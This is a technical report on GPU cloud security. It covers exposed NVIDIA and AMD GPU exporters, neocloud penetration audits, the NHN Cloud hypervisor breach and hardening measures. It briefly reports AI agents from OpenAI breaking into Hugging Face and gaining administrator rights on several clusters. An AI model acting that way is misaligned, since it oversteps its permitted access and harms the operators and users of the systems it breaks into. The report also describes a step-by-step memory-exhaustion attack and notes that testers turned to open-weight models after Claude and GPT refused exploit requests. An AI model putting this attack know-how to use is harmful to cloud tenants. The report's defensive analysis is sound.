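Some of the exposed services ran on machines rented from Nebius, Voltage Park, Lambda, Northern Data and DigitalOcean. Voltage Park had the most, with 71 servers exposing DCGM Exporter and 672 exposing Node Exporter, a Prometheus agent that reports on the server itself. Voltage Park confirmed that customers had deployed all of the DCGM Exporters and most of the Node Exporters, and its security team contacted those customers. According to Lagonsin, the other providers gave similar explanations for most of their cases.

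If those customers had rented whole servers, they were mostly exposing their own activity, not a neighbour's. The explanation also fits how easily a customer can open the port by accident. A 2024 copy of the quickstart in NVIDIA's *dcgm exporter* repository starts the exporter with one Docker command that includes `-p 9400:9400`, which publishes the port on all of the server's network addresses unless the administrator has configured Docker otherwise. On a rented server with a public address and no firewall, this puts the metrics on the internet, even if the customer only wanted to read them from the same machine, as the next line of the quickstart does.

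Across all operators, Lava found 12,096 servers with an open Node Exporter. The exporters revealed server models, operating systems, firmware versions, storage paths and network hardware. In some cases, Lava could match this data to GPU readings and work out how an AI cluster was built.

### Debugging pages beside the metrics

DCGM Exporter is written in Go, which has a built-in profiler called pprof that shows where a running program uses time and memory. The exporter served the profiler's pages under `/debug/pprof/` on the same port as the metrics, so anyone who could read the metrics could also use the profiler.

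Lava found that NVIDIA's official container serves these pages when started without any changes. It had initially assumed that administrators had turned them on by mistake. Lava reported this to NVIDIA, which published a bulletin (CVE-2026-47483) on 28 July 2026.

The attack needs no credentials and no unusual tools:

1. The attacker requests a profile that takes a certain time to record, and chooses the time.
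2. The exporter keeps the request open until the time is up and uses memory for it.
3. The attacker sends many more requests before the first ones finish.
4. The exporter runs out of memory and crashes, and administrators lose sight of the node's GPUs.

NVIDIA also lists information disclosure as a possible result. CERT.UG's *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter*, an advisory from Uganda's computer emergency team, mentions stack traces, which show the functions a program is running. The profiler can also reveal the command that started a program, which is dangerous if the command contains a password. NIST's *CVE-2026-41492 Detail* describes such a case in the database Dgraph, where an attacker could read an administrator's token from the command line through a similar debugging page.

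DCGM Exporter's command line is less sensitive. The examples in Chainguard's chart, *dcgm exporter*, contain settings such as the address of another DCGM server, and the chart has separate settings for passwords. An attacker would more likely learn an internal address from it than a credential.

The severity score of 8.2 reflects the crash much more than the leak. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists a high impact on availability, a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, so an attacker can't use the flaw to change anything. The record shows no known attacks and gives an estimated probability of exploitation below 1%. Uganda's team rates the flaw only medium.

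### Whether the crash reaches tenants' jobs

Lava also warned that the attack could disrupt AI training or inference on the same server by using up its memory and processor time. It tested the attack in a controlled environment, not on other people's servers. According to Lagonsin's account, an attacker could crash the monitoring service, and the attack "could" also affect AI jobs. The crash is well supported, but harm to a tenant's job is an inference.

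Earlier tests on a different exporter, Node Exporter, make that inference plausible for some installations. Aqua Security's *300,000+ Prometheus Servers and Exporters Exposed to DoS Attacks* reports these tests, which used the same attack. One of its two authors, Yakir Kadkoda, later co-founded Lava and is its chief technology officer. When Node Exporter ran directly on a cloud machine, the attack cut off contact with the whole machine until someone rebooted it. When it ran in a Kubernetes pod, the attack repeatedly crashed the pod, and the restarts could slow other workloads.

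The difference probably comes from memory limits. Chainguard's chart limits DCGM Exporter to 512 MiB of memory and a fifth of a processor core. If an attack pushes the exporter past the memory limit, the kernel kills it and Kubernetes restarts it, while a training job on the same node still has hundreds of gigabytes available. NVIDIA's quickstart command sets no limit, so the exporter's memory use could keep growing. But a large GPU server has far more memory than an ordinary cloud machine, so an attacker would need many more requests to fill it.

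Another reason not to remove the limit in Kubernetes is that the chart gives the exporter the priority `system-node-critical`, so Kubernetes protects the pod when the node is short of resources. If an exporter without a limit filled the node's memory, the kernel would probably kill tenants' programs first. Chainguard's limits belong to the standalone chart, so administrators who install the exporter through the GPU Operator would need to check what limit their own pods have.

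Even a crash that affects only the exporter can help a malicious tenant, because it interrupts the node's GPU monitoring without requiring permission to change node labels.

### A fix that came before the warning

NVIDIA turned the debugging pages off by default in version 4.8.2. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* (2026), that version came out on 7 May, 82 days before the bulletin. The notes list the change among ordinary improvements, while the release notes for some of the Container Toolkit's security fixes don't mention the fixes at all.

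Administrators who want the profiler now have to start the exporter with `--enable-pprof` and protect it with the web configuration file. Chainguard's chart accepts either a password or encryption, but encryption alone only hides the traffic from eavesdroppers. An attacker can still reach the profiler over an encrypted connection unless the exporter requires a password or a client certificate.

Published records disagree about whether version 4.8.2 of the exporter is safe. NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-2306* (2026) lists it as the last affected version. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists it as both affected and fixed. The release notes suggest that the affected range should end at 4.8.1, because NVIDIA released that version together with DCGM 4.5.2, the last affected version of DCGM in the same records. But version 4.8.3, from 15 July,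 strengthened the checks on the profiler option, so 4.8.2 may still have a weakness when administrators turn the profiler on. Installing 4.8.3 or later avoids this uncertainty.

NVIDIA's release names join two version numbers with a hyphen, first DCGM's and then its exporter's. Exporter 4.8.2 has the fix, so the image `4.5.3-4.8.2` includes it and `4.5.2-4.8.1` does not. Someone who compares only the first number with "4.8.2" would wrongly conclude that every current image is out of date.

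Users who get the exporter from other suppliers can wait a long time for updates. When the Linux distribution NixOS published its record of the flaw, its stable and unstable package collections both still contained exporter 4.4.0, from August 2025.

Someone can still flood the metrics page when the profiler is off. Version 4.8.4 of the exporter, released on 18 September, lets administrators limit simultaneous requests to that page and can answer several requests with one set of readings. Version 4.8.2 added GPU metrics for individual processes on time-shared and MIG cards, so administrators who update an exporter that tenants can reach should check what the new version publishes about those tenants.

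### A known weakness in Prometheus exporters

Aqua used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find about 296,000 exporters and 40,000 Prometheus servers open to the internet. Some of the Prometheus servers leaked passwords and API keys. One belonging to the carmaker Škoda revealed the names of the company's subdomains and container images, and Škoda blocked access after Aqua reported the exposure.

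The profiler was on by default in most Prometheus components at the time. The security company Cure53 had already flagged it in an audit for the Prometheus project, and Kubernetes had fixed a similar flaw in its own software under a 2019 CVE. When Aqua reported the attack, the Prometheus security team replied, "Supporting good production practices trumps protecting users from gross misconfigurations."

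The Prometheus team's position is reasonable because an exporter on a private network is much harder for an outsider to attack. On a shared cluster, however, an attacker may already have a pod on that network. NVIDIA turns the profiler off by default, which protects those clusters even if the administrator forgets to restrict the port.

Other projects are still dealing with the same problem. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-80220 postgres-exporter* (2026) describes a flaw, reported in August 2026, in which an exporter for the PostgreSQL database serves profiling pages on its unauthenticated metrics port. AMD added a switch for debugging pages in version 1.5.2 of its GPU metrics exporter and left it off by default.

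### AMD's open control port

Aliya Hassam and Allan Xavier of DigitalOcean found a more serious mistake in AMD's exporter. The exporter uses a program called GPU-Agent, which takes commands through gRPC, a system that lets one program call functions in another. By default, GPU-Agent listened on port 50061 on every network address and accepted commands without checking who sent them. AMD (2026) confirmed on 12 May that a remote attacker could change the GPU's configuration and might put it out of service. A second messaging service also listened on every address, on port 6601.

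| | NVIDIA, CVE-2026-47483 | AMD, CVE-2026-0481 |
|---|---|---|
| Open service | Profiler on the metrics port, 9400 | Control service on port 50061 |
| Needs a login | No | No |
| What an attacker can do | Crash the exporter, read debugging data | Change the GPU's configuration |
| CVSS | 8.2 (version 3.1) | 9.2 (version 4.0) |
| Installations affected | All platforms | Debian package only |
| Fixed version | 4.8.2 | 1.4.1.2 for ROCm 7.1, 1.4.0.1 for ROCm 7.0 |

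The two scores use different versions of CVSS, so they aren't directly comparable. AMD's flaw still seems worse where it applies, because the attacker can interfere with the GPU itself.

AMD says that Docker and Kubernetes deployments are not affected, but doesn't explain why. A container normally has its own network addresses, so a service that listens on all of them isn't automatically reachable at the host's public address. But other pods in the cluster could normally still connect to it. The Kubernetes version is therefore safe from co-tenants only if it restricts access to the port, for example by accepting only local connections. An administrator can check by trying to connect to port 50061 from an ordinary pod.

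AMD also argues that the practical risk is much lower in modern data centres because they usually restrict network access. Lava's scans give some reason to doubt this, because 44% of the GPUs they found belonged to neoclouds and hosting companies, which should be among the most likely to have such restrictions. However, the scans covered NVIDIA's software, and another third of the GPUs were in consumer and mining farms.

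NVIDIA's nearest equivalent to GPU-Agent is `nv-hostengine`, the DCGM server that collects the readings. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* guide, the exporter normally runs this server internally. Administrators can instead run it separately and have the exporter connect over a local socket or the network. A network connection gives them a second port to protect, and restricting port 9400 does not protect it.

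### What an internet scan can't find

Lava sells security services, so it benefits when its findings sound alarming. Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers* reports an earlier Lava scan in which 24,650 of 36,872 server management controllers gave out enough data for an attacker to try cracking their passwords offline. NVIDIA and Voltage Park have confirmed parts of the GPU study. NVIDIA acknowledged and fixed the flaw, and Voltage Park traced the exporters on its machines to customers. The totals and the estimate of the hardware's value come only from Lava.

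The scans can find a single server whose owner published port 9400, or a cluster whose administrator put the exporter on the host's network without a firewall. A default Kubernetes installation wouldn't normally appear in them. Chainguard's chart gives the exporter a `ClusterIP` address, which works only inside the cluster, and leaves host networking off.

Before version 4.8.2, any tenant who could read the metrics from inside that cluster could probably also have crashed the exporter. Lava's 2,000 servers can't be used to estimate how many clusters expose the exporter to tenants, because a cluster can block connections from the internet and still allow them from its own pods. Counting these clusters would require running a pod in each one and trying to connect to the exporter from there.

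## Audits of GPU clouds and the NHN Cloud breach

A customer of a GPU cloud provider can find out what one tenant can reach from inside a cluster, which an internet scan can't reveal. From April to July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres, tested 32 clusters from 25 GPU cloud providers, mostly with the access that any customer gets. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the findings.

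The tests were part of ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, which awards grades such as Gold and Bronze. In earlier rounds, the firm mostly checked whether providers kept their software up to date. This time, the testers also tried to exploit the weaknesses they found. They used only flaws and mistakes that were already public, some for more than three years, so a hostile customer could have prepared the same attacks.

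### Root through a flaw with a known fix

In July 2025, NVIDIA published its fix for NVIDIAScape, the toolkit flaw that lets a container image run code as root on the host. SemiAnalysis began testing about nine months later and found providers that still hadn't installed the fix.

The testers built an image containing a library that a vulnerable toolkit loads on the host. The library leaves a marker there and records which process loaded it and under which user. A program that starts inside the container then looks for these traces. Finding them is stronger evidence of the vulnerability than an old version number, because a provider may run an old toolkit with the vulnerable hook turned off.

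On several providers, the testers escaped from the container and got root on the virtual machine underneath. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machine.

If several tenants' containers share the virtual machine, the attacker can read all their data. An attacker whose virtual machine isn't shared with other customers mostly gets control of a machine they were already renting. Nanos and colleagues don't say which arrangement each provider used, or whether the GPU Operator had installed the toolkit. They show one test on a single H100 machine started from a provider's website, a set-up that doesn't need Kubernetes. The result is good evidence about the toolkit, but not about how administrators maintain the operator.

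Version checks found other old software. Microsoft's Azure, which has a Gold rating, passed the checks for the toolkit and for runc in its Kubernetes environment, but its NVIDIA driver was older than the minimum safe version in both the Kubernetes and the Slurm environment. This is consistent with how hard it is to update a driver while tenants' jobs are using it. In one comparison, an unnamed Bronze provider failed all four checks, which covered CUDA, runc, Docker and network card firmware. Its Docker version, 29.1.3, had a flaw (CVE-2026-41567) that may let a malicious container run code as root on the host.

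A failed version check suggests how slowly providers apply fixes, though it doesn't prove that an attack would work. Only a few of the providers tested had an automated system for following security bulletins. Most of the others updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

### One cluster with several faults

The most serious case involved vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant a virtual Kubernetes cluster on top of a real one. The provider let tenants share the real cluster's nodes and central services. According to Nanos and colleagues, vCluster's documentation tells providers to give tenants private nodes instead.

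From their own account, the testers could see other tenants' namespace names, the labels and taints on nodes, and the resources of the physical machines. They then found three more problems:

- The software on the cluster, including the GPU Operator, was more than two years out of date.
- The provider hadn't properly enforced a network policy that blocks connections by default, so tenants' pods could reach one another.
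- The kubelet on every node had a public internet address. The kubelet has its own API, through which a caller it accepts can run commands in the node's containers.

These problems gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials or run code in its workloads. They built a working attack for one of the three in an afternoon. The provider then set up a second tenant for the testers, and they ran code in it from their first tenant instead of taking over a real customer's workload.

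AI models gave the testers limited help with the exploits during the audit. Claude Fable refused the requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol began refusing them after a while. The testers wrote most of the code by hand or with open-weight models, which sometimes produced attacks that didn't work.

The GPU Operator was old enough to predate NVIDIA's fix for CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit flaw that lets an image mount the host's files. Unless the provider had installed a newer toolkit separately, a tenant could probably have used Wiz's published attack. Nanos and colleagues don't say whether the testers used it, or which of the three methods they completed. The provider fixed the problem mainly by upgrading vCluster and following vCluster's recommendations, which suggests that the operator wasn't the main cause.

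The GPU Operator may have been a privacy problem on this cluster too, because the weak network policy probably left DCGM Exporter's metrics page open to other tenants. The testers don't report trying to read the page.

SemiAnalysis also lists a GPU Operator shared by all tenants as an example of bad design. Tenants who share one depend on the provider for updates, including fixes.

One of the real tenants on this cluster was a company that sells access to open AI models, partly through the marketplace OpenRouter. Its users had no dealings with the cloud provider and probably didn't know which one it was, but another tenant could have exposed their prompts. SemiAnalysis adds that an attacker might also change the model's answers, for example by inserting a command that a user's coding assistant would run. The provider fixed the cluster only after several reminders over a few months.

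### A key to every tenant's metrics

Another provider gave the testers a dashboard in Grafana, a program that graphs data from Prometheus and other systems. The dashboard was supposed to show only the testers' four nodes, but it also showed another customer's machine. The provider fixed this after the testers reported it.

The testers then found that Grafana fetched its data with a Prometheus API key that could read every tenant's metrics. Only the dashboard separated one tenant from another, and with the key the testers could query Prometheus directly. The other tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

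The table lists what they could see. Nanos and colleagues don't identify the programs that collected the data, so the sources in the right-hand column are inferred from what such programs normally publish.

| What the metrics showed | Probable source |
|---|---|
| Live GPU utilisation, with many GPUs idle | DCGM Exporter |
| NVLink bandwidth in use | DCGM Exporter |
| Pod names, and the number of pods in each namespace | Kubernetes monitoring; DCGM Exporter can also supply names |
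| Slurm project names | Slurm monitoring |
| Number of requests to AI models, and the delay before each answer began | vLLM, the program serving the models |
| Storage use by directory or mount point | Server or storage monitoring |
| Readings from firewalls and switches | Network monitoring |
| Customers of companies that resell the provider's GPUs | Unclear |
| Other tenants' servers running Cockpit, a web tool for managing Linux machines | Unclear |

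Anyone who could read the project and pod names would hardly need to infer workloads from power and memory use, and request counts show how busy a competitor's AI service is. The Cockpit entries could also help an attacker choose a target. SemiAnalysis thought those servers might have a known flaw, CVE-2026-4631, but didn't test them because they belonged to other customers.

DCGM Exporter probably supplied some of the most revealing readings, but it was working as NVIDIA designed it. The provider's mistake was giving a customer's dashboard an unrestricted key, and updating the GPU Operator wouldn't have fixed that. SemiAnalysis says the provider whose customers included the intelligence agency fixed the exposure within a week.

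### The GPU software's part in each failure

At two providers, testers could also see other machines over InfiniBand, a fast network common in GPU clusters. InfiniBand separates tenants with partition keys, which control what machines are visible to one another. One provider had created a new partition but left the default one active, and a standard query returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, including other customers'. At the other provider, the testers' machines belonged both to their own partition and to the default one, which contained every machine on the network. The testers could find 80 nodes but couldn't send a test message between their own four.

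The GPU Operator didn't cause these errors, but the device plugin regression that exposed RDMA devices to tenants could have done more harm on networks partitioned this badly.

| Case | Part played by NVIDIA's GPU software | Other faults | What the testers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIAScape | A vulnerable toolkit, enough on its own | Slow updates | Root on a virtual machine |
| Shared vCluster | An old GPU Operator, with no stated role in the attack | Shared nodes, weak network policy, public kubelets, old vCluster | Code running in a second tenant that they owned |
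| Prometheus key | Probably supplied the GPU readings | A key that could read everything | Access to every tenant's metrics |
| InfiniBand partitions | None reported | Default partition left in use | Lists of other machines on the network |

### How far the audit can be generalised

SemiAnalysis didn't choose its 25 providers at random. The providers supplied clusters for a published rating, so they could prepare for the tests, and those with something to hide may have stayed away. Both effects would make the industry look safer than it is. But a test cluster can also be worse than what customers get. One of the two providers with partition errors had also left out another InfiniBand key. That provider said the cluster wasn't ready for production and that it had rushed to hand over the machines.

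The article also gives few counts. SemiAnalysis reports only that "multiple" providers of the 25 had the toolkit flaw, so readers cannot calculate how common the flaw is. It also leaves the providers in the worst cases unnamed, which protects their customers but keeps outsiders from checking the findings or hearing the providers' side.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in finding problems. It sells research, and the article is partly paywalled and promotes the firm's ratings and free audit tool. When providers were slow to respond or hostile, the firm told their customers and investors about the flaws, which puts considerable pressure on a company to cooperate.

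The providers' own responses lend the findings some support. SemiAnalysis told each provider how to reproduce the problems, and says it either received written confirmation of a fix or verified the fix itself. After SemiAnalysis published an earlier InfiniBand finding, from a test in November 2025, the provider's marketing team asked it twice to remove or rephrase the sentence. The team was worried about the brand and said that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of that year, but it apparently didn't deny that the endpoints had been visible.

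### Malware on NHN Cloud's hypervisors

SemiAnalysis's testers stopped at the virtual machine. In South Korea, real attackers reached the layer beneath it, though not necessarily by the same path.

NHN Cloud is one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, with more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea and government bodies. It built and runs the National AI Data Center in Gwangju. Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud Recruits Users for National AI Data Center High-Performance Computing* describes the site as a centre for companies, research institutions and universities. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients, and that NHN Cloud added NVIDIA B300 GPUs there in August 2026.

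On 6 December 2026, the company said in a published notice that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to enter a container at the site. It said it had also found malware on hypervisors, the software that divides a physical server into isolated virtual machines, and that some customers' virtual servers on the affected hypervisors had exchanged traffic with outside systems.

The known dates are:

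| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November, about 05:25 | First recorded attempt to break in |
| 5 December | NHN Cloud notices or confirms the breach, according to press reports |
| 6 December | It publishes the notice |
| 7 December, 09:00 | It finishes emergency work and restores API access in all regions |

These dates don't show how long the attackers were inside. Antipov (2026) writes in *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* that investigators were still trying to determine when the attackers first gained control.

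NHN Cloud blocked the attackers' addresses, isolated the nodes they had used and revoked access rights that might have leaked. It also shut off the API of a management tool the attackers had compromised. It reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and asked customers to search their logs for two network addresses. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) mentions a flood of traffic that disrupted another NHN Cloud region on 4 December, but the company hasn't linked it to the breach.

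Press accounts differ on whether customers lost data. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit*, reports that the company said the attackers stole none. Most other accounts say only that NHN Cloud hasn't confirmed a leak of personal data. Faisal adds that, according to the company, the attack exposed the content of services on some customers' servers. The Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, in *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026), describes the notices to affected customers as warnings of a possible leak. The lack of a confirmed leak doesn't prove that customers' data is safe, especially while the investigation continues.

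### What NHN Cloud has not disclosed

NHN Cloud hasn't identified the flaws or the driver version, or explained how the attackers got from the container to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) lists other undisclosed details, including the privileges the attackers needed, the malware they used and the number of customers affected. NHN Cloud says it applied security patches but hasn't said which ones.

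Some reports suggest flaws that the attackers may have used. ThreatRoundup names five high-severity ones from NVIDIA's 30 September bulletin but notes that nobody knows whether the attackers used any of them. The bulletin contained many more flaws rated high, so these five are not a meaningful shortlist. Only the timing connects the breach to the driver flaw that NVIDIA disclosed the day after NHN Cloud's notice. NHN Cloud hasn't linked the breach to the Container Toolkit.

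Spider's Web's *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum. Tak się kończy brak aktualizacji sterowników* (2026) blames missing driver updates in its headline, but the article offers only hearsay that the company was using an old, unpatched version. A routine update might have stopped the attack if that is true, but even a fully updated node would have been vulnerable if the attackers used a flaw that NVIDIA didn't yet know about. Administrators can't tell which was the case until NHN Cloud publishes the driver version.

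How the attackers reached the hypervisors is just as important, and it remains unclear. SemiAnalysis considers a virtual machine around each container a valuable second barrier. The breach would be evidence against that barrier if the attackers broke through it, but much weaker evidence if the container ran outside a virtual machine or if they reached the hypervisors with stolen credentials. NHN Cloud hasn't said how the compromised management tool was involved in the intrusion.

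The GPU Operator's role is also unknown, because KBY Technologies, Faisal and ThreatRoundup don't report that the site used the operator, or even Kubernetes. The breach therefore concerns the driver that the operator can install, not the operator's own permissions or settings.

### Known weaknesses and actual attacks

SemiAnalysis's audit is evidence that weaknesses persist. Its testers could choose their targets, repeat an attack and describe what made it work, and they found a toolkit flaw still unpatched long after a fix was available. They didn't show that criminals had used it. At NHN Cloud, an attacker put malware on the hypervisors of a working GPU cloud. But one breach doesn't show how often such attacks happen, and the explanation of its cause comes from the company itself. The many news reports add little independent confirmation because they rely largely on the company's notice.

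The evidence doesn't support combining the audit's container escape and the Gwangju hypervisor takeover into a single attack chain. The container escape used the toolkit, while NHN Cloud blames the driver, and nobody has shown that the Gwangju attackers passed through the kind of virtual machine where the testers stopped.

Administrators elsewhere can learn more from a breach when the victim publishes details. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to the timeline in Nanos and colleagues, the agents ran their own code on a Kubernetes service that processes datasets, and 13 hours later they had administrator rights on several clusters. The timeline doesn't mention GPU software or explain how the agents moved between systems. But it does report that Hugging Face had no policy on the affected cluster to reject privileged pods or host path mounts,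 which is information any administrator can act on. NHN Cloud has given administrators two network addresses to search for, but no driver version to compare with their own.

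## Measures that reduce the risk

Until NHN Cloud names the flaw that let attackers in, administrators elsewhere can't check for it. They can still install current versions of the driver and toolkit, which fix the known flaws. They can also limit what an attacker gains from an unknown flaw. Most advice on doing this comes from product documentation, and researchers have tested only a few of the measures against real attacks.

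### Fewer privileged agents

If an administrator puts the driver in the host's operating system image and sets `driver.enabled=false`, the operator doesn't deploy the driver pod. An attacker who takes over a GPU node then won't find the driver manager's API token there and can't use it to evict tenants' pods across the cluster. Without this setting, according to NVIDIA, the driver pod's init container still starts on each node to look for a driver, even if every host already has one.

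A preinstalled driver also suits hosts that accept only signed kernel modules. NVIDIA wrote in an older article on edge computing that many platforms put signed drivers in the base image to support secure boot, which blocks unsigned code, and measured boot, which records what the machine loaded. Platforms that require signed drivers can't use the operator's driver containers. NVIDIA's Fleet Command, a service for managing servers at remote sites, preinstalls its drivers.

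Administrators who preinstall the driver have to handle upgrades themselves, without the operator's upgrade controller to empty each node in turn before its driver changes. A preinstalled driver is also no safer against a tenant who exploits it, because the same code runs in the kernel.

On hosts that already have the Container Toolkit, setting `toolkit.enabled=false` removes the pod that can write to containerd's configuration and reach its socket. The toolkit's runtime program and hooks stay on the host, so a malicious image could still exploit them. The setting also does little against someone who can edit the ClusterPolicy, because they can turn the pod back on and choose its image.

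Administrators can switch off DCGM Exporter and MIG Manager in the same way. If they need the exporter but not its profiling metrics, they can run it as an ordinary user without `SYS_ADMIN` by following the instructions in Chainguard's chart, *dcgm exporter*. The chart gives the exporter an API token only if an enabled option, such as pod labels, needs one.

Administrators can turn on the NRI plugin with `cdi.nriPluginEnabled=true` so that the toolkit no longer edits containerd's configuration. A privileged agent still runs on every GPU node, because NVIDIA runs the plugin in the toolkit's own DaemonSet. RKE2 labels the plugin experimental. Its main security benefit for a shared cluster is that only pods in listed namespaces may request management devices.

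### Guarding the operator

NVIDIA advises administrators to keep everyone else out of the operator's namespace. But if the administrator doesn't specify a namespace during installation, Helm puts all the components in `default`, where ordinary users may be able to create pods.

Kubernetes has a built-in admission check that enforces its Pod Security Standards per namespace. If tenants' namespaces have the label `pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce=baseline`, Kubernetes rejects any pod there that would run in privileged mode, see the host's process list or mount a host path. This prevents a tenant, or someone who has stolen a tenant's credentials, from getting root on a node just by requesting it in a manifest.

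The operator's own namespace has to be exempt from the Baseline level, which forbids the privileged mode, `hostPID` and host path mounts that the driver container needs. If an administrator enforced Baseline there, Kubernetes would refuse to create the driver pods, and new GPU nodes would not get a driver. Pods already running would continue until something restarted them, so the mistake might go unnoticed for weeks.

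This check covers a pod's settings but not its image, so it can't distinguish NVIDIA's driver pod from an attacker's pod in the exempt namespace. A custom admission policy could allow privileged pods there only if their images come from an approved registry.

Baseline doesn't stop tenants from exploiting the toolkit and driver flaws, because the attacks work from pods with no special settings. It also ignores `runtimeClassName: nvidia` and the variable `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`, which together can give a pod every GPU on the node. A separate rule could refuse that runtime class in tenants' namespaces, but it would also block older GPU jobs that use the class legitimately. Where the toolkit is preinstalled, NVIDIA tells administrators to make `nvidia` the default runtime, so a pod doesn't have to name it. An image can also set the variable, and a policy that checks only manifests won't detect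 it.

Administrators can guard against substituted images by specifying each image by digest instead of by tag. Someone who controls the registry can put different software behind a tag such as `v26.7.2`, but a digest is a hash of the image's contents, so it changes if the image does. Chainguard's chart has a digest setting that overrides the tag. According to NVIDIA, the operator's list of release images has included those used only by its OpenShift-style installation bundle since version 26.7.1, which helps administrators copy or approve every image in advance.

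Pinned digests need maintenance and can cause faults. NVIDIA's bundle pinned a device plugin image built only for Intel and AMD processors, so the plugin failed on Arm servers until version 26.3.1. NVIDIA fixed a similar fault in another component in version 26.7.2.

Pinning also doesn't stop someone who can edit the ClusterPolicy, because they can specify another image. An admission rule on ClusterPolicy and NVIDIADriver objects could require images to come from the approved registry. That registry may have to be the administrator's own. Cozystack, for example, tells administrators to build the vGPU Manager image themselves because NVIDIA doesn't allow others to redistribute the software. Anyone who can upload to that registry can then choose code that runs as root on the host, unless an admission policy also checks the image for a trusted signature.

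### User namespaces

Linux normally treats root inside a container as root on the host, with some powers removed. An attacker who escapes from such a container is therefore root on the node (Kubernetes, 2026). A user namespace avoids this. If a pod's manifest sets `hostUsers: false`, the kubelet gives the pod a range of user IDs that no other pod on the node has. Root in the container (user 0) might then be the unprivileged user 131072 on the host.

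User namespaces would make toolkit escapes much less useful to a tenant with a GPU pod. An attacker who mounted the host's root directory could read only files that are open to every user, which normally excludes service account tokens and other tenants' private files. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* reports that the feature has blocked several vulnerabilities rated high or critical, none of them in GPU software.

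In version 26.3.1 of the GPU Operator, GPU pods couldn't use the feature because the toolkit's hook ran as the unprivileged user and couldn't read `config.json`, the file it used to find the container's root directory. NVIDIA told administrators to leave the setting out.

Since version 26.7.1, the hook can get the directory's path from the runtime instead, but NVIDIA describes this fix only for Podman with crun, and containerd normally uses runc. NVIDIA doesn't mention `hostUsers` in the known issues for the 26.7 releases, but it doesn't announce support for it either. An administrator can test whether it works by starting a pod with `hostUsers: false` and one GPU.

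Even if that works, clusters in practice need Linux 6.3 or later and either containerd 2.0 or a recent CRI-O. Pods with a user namespace also can't mount NFS volumes, which are a common way to share training data.

The driver container can't run in a user namespace because it uses `hostPID`, which Kubernetes doesn't allow in combination with user namespaces, and because it loads kernel modules, which a pod in a user namespace can't do. User namespaces also don't protect against a driver flaw that lets a tenant write to kernel memory, such as the one Lin and colleagues exploited in GPUBreach.

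### gVisor and the calls that still reach the driver

gVisor puts a program called the Sentry between a container and the host's kernel. The Sentry handles most system calls itself, so a tenant can't reach most bugs in the host's kernel. A seccomp filter also limits the calls that the Sentry can make, in case an attacker takes it over.

The Sentry can't replace NVIDIA's driver in this way, because only the real driver can operate the GPU. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a component called nvproxy that copies each supported `ioctl` request into the Sentry's memory and then sends it to the host's driver almost unchanged. These requests still reach the host:

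- **Device files.** Tenants can use `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm` and the numbered file for each card. The pod that penetration testers examined on OpenShift also had `/dev/nvidia-uvm-tools` and `/dev/nvidia-modeset`, which gVisor would have hidden.
- **Basic commands.** gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy*, a design proposal from 2023, lists 14 `nvidia.ko` commands that programs are known to use, including those that allocate, map and free memory.
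- **Control commands.** One of the 14, `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL`, carries another command inside it. ibondarenko1, in *nvproxy*, a proposed code change from April 2026, counted 183 inner commands whose contents gVisor checks.
- **Unchecked data.** ibondarenko1 also found two kinds of control command through which gVisor passed up to 1 MB of data to the driver without checking it. A gVisor developer agreed with the proposal to block them but warned that some NVIDIA libraries had still used one of them in driver version 525. The proposal was open in April.

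The seccomp filter can't read the inner control commands, because programs pass them in memory. An attacker who took over the Sentry could therefore send the driver any control command.

gVisor blocks a driver flaw if reaching it takes a command that gVisor doesn't support. Otherwise the request goes through, and the project itself tells users to keep updating the driver. Quarkslab found its flaws in the driver's memory functions, some of which every CUDA program needs, so gVisor might well have forwarded the requests in that exploit.

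Each gVisor release supports only specific driver versions, mostly those that Google's Kubernetes service offers, so administrators may have to wait for a new gVisor release before they can install a driver fix. gVisor also lacks the device files that MIG needs and doesn't integrate with NVIDIA's Kubernetes device plugin, so it may not work outside Google's service.

gVisor supports NVIDIA's own runtime only in legacy mode, where Wiz's attack using CVE-2024-0132 could expose the host's files inside the sandbox. gVisor therefore protects well against ordinary Linux bugs but only partially against flaws in GPU software.

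### A virtual machine around each pod

Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates its isolation as stronger than gVisor's, though with higher memory use and slower starts.

Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes how a pod gets its GPU:

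1. The VFIO Manager binds the GPU to `vfio-pci`, the generic host driver for passing a device to a virtual machine.
2. The tenant's pod requests `nvidia.com/pgpu`, and a device plugin on the host allocates a card.
3. The Kata runtime asks the kubelet which card that is and starts a virtual machine with the card attached.
4. A start-up program inside the virtual machine loads NVIDIA's kernel modules and uses the toolkit's `nvidia-ctk` to write a CDI description.
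5. Kata's agent, also inside the virtual machine, creates the tenant's container from that description.

The table shows where each component runs. It combines Kata's description with NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers*.

| Component | Ordinary GPU node | Kata node |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA kernel driver | Host | Each virtual machine |
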